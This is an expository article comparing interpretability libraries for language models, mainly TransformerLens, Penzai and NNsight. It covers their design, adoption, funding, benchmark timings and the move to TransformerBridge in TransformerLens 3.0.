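Compilation is a bigger problem for hooks than for Penzai's edits. By default, a compiled PyTorch model doesn't run hooks added after compilation, whereas edits to a Penzai model always take effect under JAX.

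JAX recompiles whenever the model's structure changes, so a researcher who moves an ablation layer through Gemma's 28 blocks triggers 28 compilations. The researcher can avoid this by first inserting a layer that multiplies by 1 into every block. They can then ablate any of the 448 heads by changing one number to 0, and JAX compiles the model only once.

### New architectures

The older TransformerLens class needs a conversion function for each new family of models, and sometimes new code in the shared class. The library's analysis tools are also built for models that predict tokens. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for reward models, which give a whole text a single score. GPT-2 small's unembedding has 50,257 × 768 entries, while a reward model of the same width needs only one row of 768. TransformerLens' functions for selecting a token or comparing its logit don't apply to reward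 models, so the new library rebuilds the hooks on top of Hugging Face's models.

TransformerLens' own wrapper needs an adapter for each architecture to connect its names to the model's parts. The names can't all be the same across architectures. Mamba models, for example, use a running state instead of attention, so their hook points include a convolution but no attention pattern. The project tests the Mamba adapters separately because its general benchmark assumes a transformer.

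To support a new architecture in Penzai, someone has to rearrange existing layers, write any that are missing and convert the weights. A reward model should be relatively easy, since only the last layer differs. Garçon's set of probe points could vary with the architecture, so Anthropic didn't have to fit a new model into a common form. However, an experiment written for one model might not run on another.

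### Johnson's criticism of TransformerLens

Johnson credits TransformerLens with supporting many kinds of intervention, but criticizes it for making users manage the global state of hooks and for not supporting efficient sampling or computation on several devices.

The point about hooks is largely correct, although "global" is too strong, because hooks belong to one model object and two separately loaded models don't share them. But any code that uses the same object runs with its hooks, including code in another notebook cell. Removing hooks automatically makes accidents less likely but doesn't change the design. Storing hooks on the model object is a serious obstacle in JAX, which is designed for pure functions, and mostly an inconvenience in PyTorch.

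When sampling, TransformerLens' `generate` uses a key-value cache by default. The page that documents this is undated, but an older copy of the documentation, hosted under co-author Joseph Bloom's account, already lists a module for key-value caching and another for managing devices. The *Getting Started* page at the project's present address includes a list of models dated 23 April 2024, which suggests that the older copy, and therefore both modules, existed before Johnson's paper appeared in August 2024.

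The criticism is fairer if "efficient" means as fast as software built for serving many users. When `generate` processes several texts at once, it keeps running the model on those that have already ended and throws away the output. If seven texts end after 20 tokens and an eighth continues to 200, the model generates 1,600 tokens, only 340 of which are used. Serving software can replace finished texts with new ones.

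The claim about devices was probably also wrong by August 2024, if the device module in the older copy already provided `n_devices`. Unlike JAX, that setting couldn't split a layer across devices or make a single text run faster. The claim is certainly wrong today, because the 2026 wrapper adds Hugging Face's automatic layer placement and per-device memory limits.

Penzai's design doesn't depend on these two claims. Developers of a hook-based library can add caching and multi-GPU support, but they would find it much harder to add a model object that shows every intervention and lets users rearrange its parts.

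### One general class or many small parts

A different weakness is that TransformerLens' general-purpose model code can be "difficult to read", as its developers warn in their *Getting Started* guide. The main file alone had 827 statements in May 2026, of which the project's tests ran 66%, according to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). Other files contain more components.

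The number of settings matters more than the number of lines. Five independent yes-or-no settings describe 32 possible models. Someone who wants to know what GPT-2 does has to find the right branch for each setting. Penzai's builder functions select these branches in advance.

The two approaches are more similar than this suggests, because Penzai's Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models all use the same basic classes with different layers inside them. The builder functions still need to distinguish between architectures, but a researcher who only wants to study a finished model doesn't have to read them. The researcher does have to learn how the combinators pass data between their child layers.

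Fixed hook names are more convenient for running one experiment on many models. Penzai's selectors can also find the same kind of layer in different models, but the result of selecting by type depends on how each model uses that layer. If a new model had a second softmax inside its attention layers, code that selects every softmax would edit both. Penzai is better suited to changing how one model works, because the researcher can see and replace the relevant part.

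## Why TransformerLens became the default, and why it stopped reimplementing models

TransformerLens became the usual choice for open research, even though Penzai's edits are easier to inspect than hooks and Redwood's expressions are better suited to claims about single routes. A July 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, calls it a "key practical tool" for circuit analysis. A month later, *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) described it as widely used, although its own software for running interpretability experiments builds on a rival library, NNsight. By then, TransformerLens' maintainers had deprecated the model reimplementation that made the library popular.

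### What the usage figures measure

TransformerLens' lead shows more clearly in its GitHub forks than in its stars. Forks are the better sign of use, because people usually fork a project to change its code, while they can star one with a single click because they like it or want to remember it. Ecosyste.ms recorded 954 stars and 216 forks for TransformerLens on 22 May 2024, or about one fork for every four stars. On 11 May 2025 it recorded 1,779 stars and 62 forks for Penzai, or about one fork for every 29 stars. An undated page on SourcePulse, which tracks GitHub projects, gives TransformerLens about 2,000 stars and NNsight 626, so by stars alone Penzai would be almost as popular as TransformerLens and far more popular than NNsight.

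Projects that depend on the library are better evidence of use. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote in a comment on Manifund, a charitable fundraising site, that over 500 public repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood and Apollo Research. The comment was an appeal for donations, but readers could check the claim on GitHub.

The available figures for Penzai are much lower. Fervers and colleagues found no use of it in almost 12,000 repositories linked from papers. An undated profile by beam, *google-deepmind/penzai*, lists ten contributors and a last commit a year earlier. Redwood's rust_circuit seems to have no comparable public figures, but Redwood itself recommends TransformerLens to newcomers.

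Papers that use TransformerLens are harder to count, but its readme lists eight research projects, mostly from 2023. The library therefore had an established group of users before Penzai appeared. Nanda took part in five of the projects, so his own collaborations evidently helped the library spread. Other teams used it for the remaining three, including the automated circuit search ACDC.

### An early public release

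The only way to check an explanation for TransformerLens' success is to compare TransformerLens with other libraries that had some of the same advantages.

Garçon couldn't become a public standard because Anthropic never released it. Anyone could install rust_circuit from PyPI, but they would find no description of how to use it. A closer comparison is baukit, a set of PyTorch utilities for reading and editing activations. David Bau released it in 2022, the same year as EasyTransformer, so an early public release alone doesn't explain why TransformerLens was more widely adopted. People still use baukit, but an early version of the paper on NNsight, which Bau co-wrote, calls it a "spiritual predecessor" of the newer library. Besides access to activations, TransformerLens gave researchers the same names for every model, ready-made analysis functions and a large amount of teaching material.

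The early start probably mattered more in the competition with Penzai. TransformerLens was almost two years old when Johnson's paper appeared, and researchers already had working code and published results to build on. However, Penzai might have struggled even if it had come first, because it requires JAX. Its low use is consistent with both explanations. NNsight provides a partial test, because it uses PyTorch and its paper came out only a month before Johnson's. Developers of several newer tools have chosen NNsight, so arriving late didn't by itself prevent a library from gaining users.

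### Small models and free notebooks

Nanda argued that researchers could make progress on important problems with a small model in a Colab notebook, Google's hosted programming environment. GPT-2 small's weights take up about 0.5 GB in single precision. A free Colab GPU has about 15 GB of memory, while Penzai's Gemma tutorial needs 24 GB. Penzai also can't load GPT-2, so students couldn't use it to repeat the best-known circuit study.

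Most researchers did work with small or weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were already available, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering problems kept researchers from using them.

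A library that works well with small models suits this kind of research, but some researchers may also have chosen small models because TransformerLens supported them. Early versions couldn't handle most models above 7 billion parameters. The survey can't show whether the choice of library or the choice of small models came first. PyTorch also doesn't explain why people preferred TransformerLens to baukit, since both use it.

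### Courses

Callum McDougall's tutorials for ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, use TransformerLens throughout. Students write GPT-2 from scratch, find induction heads and then replicate the indirect object identification study, with exercises and solutions at each step. By the end they know the library's hook names and have working code for activation and path patching, so they have a good reason to use it for their first project.

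McDougall commented on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". This is evidence that the library helped the course, but not that the course made the library popular. It is likely that teachers chose the library partly because most researchers already used it, and that their students then made it more popular.

Good documentation alone didn't have the same effect. Penzai has detailed guides and a long worked example, but no comparable course. If courses matter, NNsight should benefit too, because McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for a later version of ARENA. No one has published figures on how many students went on to use TransformerLens or NNsight.

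### Maintenance and funding

Development of TransformerLens continued after Nanda moved on to other work. An older package description lists Joseph Bloom as maintainer. Bryce Meyer later took over, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. The piwheels page for *transformer-lens* shows 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025. Penzai only went from version 0.2.0 to 0.2.5 in roughly the same period, and Redwood's researchers had left the field.

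From version 2.0, the maintainers also promised not to break existing code before the next major version. According to the TransformerLens announcement, features marked as deprecated in 2.x would stay until 3.0. This matters to teachers and developers of other tools, who would otherwise have to repair their code whenever an update broke it.

This work needed little money by the standards of AI research. In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, the project asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a contributor named Fabian. The full goal of $30,000 would keep Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda had suggested the application and paid for two months of work. He disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit, though he had no financial interest in it. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded through the end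 of the year.

Most of the research in the gallery came before this maintenance, so maintenance better explains why researchers could stay with TransformerLens than why they first chose it. Popularity also made the maintenance possible, since donors supported Meyer because so many people already depended on the library. Penzai had fewer users, so its developers had less reason to continue. The arrangement was still fragile, and when Meyer needed to step back, the project found a successor in Larson, who had worked with him in an earlier job.

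### Tools built on TransformerLens

Other developers built on TransformerLens, which made it harder for users to switch to another library. Two of the main examples involve sparse dictionaries, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning a person can recognize. TransformerLens once had its own class for running models with sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of sparse dictionary. Version 2.0 removed the class and referred users to SAELens, a separate library under Bloom's GitHub account.

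*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the circuit-tracing library that Anthropic's fellowship program produced. The library uses transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features. To measure how strongly one feature drives another, it holds the attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features, so one backward pass gives each earlier feature's exact direct effect on it. TransformerLens already had hook points for both the patterns and the divisors.

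In one test, Hanna and colleagues prompted the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for "Texas" between the features for "Dallas" and the answer. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for "California" to ten times their usual strength. The probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, and the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. Changing only the state changed the answer, so the model had evidently used the state to find the capital.

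By default, circuit-tracer's model class is a subclass of HookedTransformer, so users can apply any TransformerLens hook to it. Users can choose NNsight instead, which supports every language model on Hugging Face. In November 2025, however, this option was experimental and slower, and it couldn't move parts of the model out of GPU memory while computing a circuit.

Developers can also build tools for a library because it already has users, so the tools may not be what attracted those users. Existing tools discouraged people from leaving TransformerLens, but some developers still built new ones on NNsight, a wrapper. These include Dumas's nnterp, Bayat Makou and colleagues' Murano, and *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers' predictions. Murano also works with SAELens, so researchers can now use SAELens without TransformerLens.

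### How NNsight delays an experiment

NNsight works with any PyTorch model and leaves the original code in place. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with three neurons in Llama 3.1:

```python
lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
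```

The intervention sets the three neurons to 10 at the last position, and the model then predicts "lie" instead of "truth". When Python reaches the second-to-last line, there are no activations to change yet. In the 2024 design, `mlp.input` is a placeholder, and NNsight records each operation on it in an "intervention graph". The model runs only when the `with` block ends, which programmers call deferred execution. NNsight then carries out the recorded operations at the right points in the forward pass and keeps the values marked with `save()`.

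The graph has edges that carry values from the model to the researcher's operations and others that carry results back. It must not contain a cycle. For example, a researcher can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 16 in a single run, but using a value from layer 20 to change layer 16 would take two runs, because layer 20 depends on layer 16. Before running the real model, NNsight can also check the operations on arrays that have a shape but no data, which catches many mistakes.

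NNsight can do activation patching in a single forward pass because it can batch several prompts. In an example from the paper's earlier version by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, one prompt asks for the city of the Colosseum and the other for the city of the Louvre. Copying the layer-5 output at the end of "Colosseum" to the matching position in "Louvre" changes the model's answer to the second prompt from "Paris" to "Rome".

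Like NNsight, *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) wraps existing models. Researchers describe interventions in a configuration instead of writing a hook for each. The interventions can contain trainable parameters, so a researcher who doesn't know which part of an activation carries some information can train the intervention to find it.

### NDIF and shared models

Because an NNsight experiment is a graph, a researcher can save it as a file and send it to another computer. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs. It splits the largest ones, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, across several GPUs and coordinates them much as Garçon does.

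Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that every Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon's use of arbitrary Python code makes sharing unsafe. Users who trust each other could still share a Garçon server, so separate copies aren't technically required.

Early access to NDIF required a US affiliation. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible cluster for European researchers and notes that general-purpose supercomputers aren't designed for this kind of interactive work. TransformerLens didn't offer remote access, so its users still had to find a machine that could hold the model.

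### Are wrappers faster?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four PyTorch libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured how long each took to load a model and to patch activations for one batch of 32 indirect object identification prompts. The times are in seconds:

| | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
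| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as NNsight to load a model, probably because it had to convert the weights. For Llama, the difference was about 15 seconds. The delay is annoying when a notebook crashes but matters little in an experiment that runs for an hour.

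Patching times were comparable on Gemma and Llama, where TransformerLens was slightly faster than the other libraries, but on GPT-2 XL it took 2.8 times as long. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that patching times are comparable for all three models and don't discuss the GPT-2 XL difference.

In the earlier version, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs and also found TransformerLens slower on GPT-2 XL, at 0.114 seconds compared with 0.068 for NNsight. They gave no TransformerLens results for Gemma 7B or Llama 3 70B because of "an issue with multi-GPU processing". This somewhat supports Johnson's complaint the following month that TransformerLens didn't handle several devices well. The library had a setting for using several devices, but it apparently didn't work reliably.

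Remote execution on NDIF avoided loading the model but added a roughly constant delay to each patching run. It became faster than running the model on the researchers' own machine at about 3 billion parameters. NNsight's developers made these measurements, but even they found that NNsight had little speed advantage over the other libraries when run locally. Speed alone therefore gave TransformerLens' maintainers little reason to abandon their reimplementation.

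### Why the maintainers changed course

TransformerLens stopped reimplementing models mainly because adding them took so much work. Larson calls this the "single biggest pain point" of the first two major versions. Every new architecture had to fit into one shared transformer class, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could introduce a bug. The library fell behind the models people wanted to study, and requests for new models accumulated.

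The single class worked well in 2022, when most researchers studied GPT-2 and similar models. But each later architecture could bring a different normalization, position encoding or attention mechanism, which the maintainers had to reimplement and check. Hugging Face's developers were already doing this work, often with help from the company that had trained the model. The maintainers, a small team paid through donations, couldn't keep up with them.

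TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, therefore uses Hugging Face's own code. The new class is called TransformerBridge:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex")

resid   = cache["blocks.0.hook_in"]
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
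```

According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `boot_transformers` loads the model, its configuration and its tokenizer from Hugging Face. It then selects an adapter for the architecture, translates the configuration into TransformerLens' terms and adds the hook points. The adapter specifies which parts of the Hugging Face model correspond to the embedding, attention, MLP and normalization components. If a model packs its query, key and value weights together, the bridge still provides them separately for each head.

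Larson contrasts "one adapter per architecture" with one implementation per model. This slightly exaggerates the change, because the old class already supported whole families of models, with one conversion function per family. Someone still has to write code for every new architecture, but that code mostly identifies the model's parts instead of reproducing their calculations.

### The cost of wrapping

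TransformerLens now depends on code that its maintainers don't control. Its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* includes a patch for a fault in Hugging Face's code, and the developers plan to remove the patch once Hugging Face fixes the fault. The same page describes how the test setup for the Apertus language model switches to the slower "eager" attention, which the bridge uses so that hooks can read the attention patterns. The page calls this matching "the bridge's implementation", which suggests that the bridge still has some attention code of its own.

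The maintainers test each adapter by comparing its outputs with those of the original Hugging Face model. They also need to repeat these tests when Hugging Face changes its code. Dumas's nnterp runs checks every time it loads a model, including whether attention weights add up to 1 and whether interventions affect the output. These checks caught the change in Hugging Face's version 4.54 on the day it appeared. They can detect a problem before it affects an experiment, but they can't guarantee that every hook is correct.

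### How many models it supports

According to Larson, TransformerLens 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at its release. Version 2.0 had supported about two dozen families. In an update during the beta, Meyer had said that version 2 supported about 200 models and that version 3 had "hypothetical support for almost 5k".

The number of models grew so quickly because one adapter can cover many sets of weights. A recent change in the repository's mirror on GitCode, a code-hosting site, adds an adapter for Marian, a translation architecture with 154 models. The adapter handles details such as fixed position embeddings, a scale factor on the token embeddings and an extra bias on the logits. The change is called "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", which probably refers to Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Larson had already announced a tool that would use Claude to draft new adapters. Other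 recent changes test the bridge on image and audio models, whereas Nanda wrote the library for GPT-style models.

TransformerLens may support a model that nobody has tested. Its *TransformerBridge Models* lists a status and a verification date for each model, and notes that more models are still being verified. The tests of text quality cover only English. An adapter that works for one model will usually work for others with the same architecture, but a researcher should check the model's status before relying on it.

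### Unmodified weights by default

The old class folded and centered the weights when it loaded a model. The bridge leaves them unchanged, so its logits and activations match the original model's. This helps researchers compare their results with ordinary use of the model, but it can silently change the results of older analysis code.

For example, researchers often estimate how much each head contributes to an answer by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding. Suppose a model with RMS normalization has a residual stream with two entries and a final scale of (2, 0.5). The difference between the unembedding vectors for "Hart" and "Carroll" is (1, 3). Folding the scale into this difference gives (2 × 1, 0.5 × 3) = (2, 1.5). Two heads then get these scores, before division by the same normalization divisor:

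| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Score with original weights | 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 |
| Score with folded weights | 4 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 9.5 | 1 × 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 |

The model applies the scale before the unembedding, so the folded weights correctly rank head A above head B. Code that multiplies head outputs directly by the original weights ranks head B first without raising an error. The researcher has to apply the scale separately or fold it into the weights.

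TransformerLens' migration guide recommends calling `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` for code that depends on the old processing. By default, the call folds the normalization scales and value biases and centers the same weights as before. Users can turn off individual steps, or keep the old component names without changing any weights. The setting matters for anyone who ablates heads with zeros, because folding the value biases changes what zeroing a head removes.

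Older findings can be reproduced without the rewritten weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of the indirect object identification study in Murano, which runs Hugging Face's model through NNsight. Patching the three name mover heads again reduced the logit difference the most, and patching the two negative name mover heads increased it the most. Replacing the outputs of all three name mover heads with their averages barely changed the logit difference (from 3.484 to 3.520), much as Wang and colleagues had found.

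Patching the route from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of later heads gave mixed results. It lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the normal and altered prompts for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. The new experiment also differed from the original in other ways, so this discrepancy isn't evidence that TransformerLens' copy had distorted the earlier study's results. The main heads in the circuit are the same in both versions of the model.

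### What users have to change

Many notebooks can switch to the bridge with only a new import, a new line to load the model and a call to turn on compatibility mode. The functions for tokenizing text, running the model with hooks, saving activations and generating text keep their names, and the attention weights keep their shapes. The bridge gives many hook points new names, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, but still accepts the old ones. Short model names such as "gpt2" also work for now, but they trigger a warning to use the full Hugging Face name.

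The bridge drops four loading options. `n_devices` and `move_to_device` controlled where the model ran, `first_n_layers` loaded only the first part of a model, and `n_ctx` set the maximum text length. At the April release, Larson still listed loading models onto several GPUs as future work, so researchers who had split a large model with `n_devices` couldn't simply switch. The bridge has since gained Hugging Face's automatic placement of layers, but it has no direct replacement for `first_n_layers`, which let someone studying layer 5 of a 32-layer model keep most of the weights out of memory.

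The old class still works in version 3, and the migration guide sets no firm deadline for users who don't need the new architectures. But the maintainers are putting new architectures and improvements to the hooks into the bridge.

TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about how certain it is that the old HookedTransformer class will be removed. According to a warning in the model tables, the class "will be removed in the next major version". Larson writes that the maintainers intend to remove it, but will inform users "if and when" they make the decision official. The old hook names may be removed at the same time, because keeping two sets of names takes extra work.

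Removing the class would break circuit-tracer's default setup as published in 2025 and any course material that still loads models the old way. Researchers could still run such code by installing TransformerLens 2, but they wouldn't get new models or most bug fixes. To use the code with later versions, they would have to move it to the bridge and check whether their results depended on the rewritten weights.
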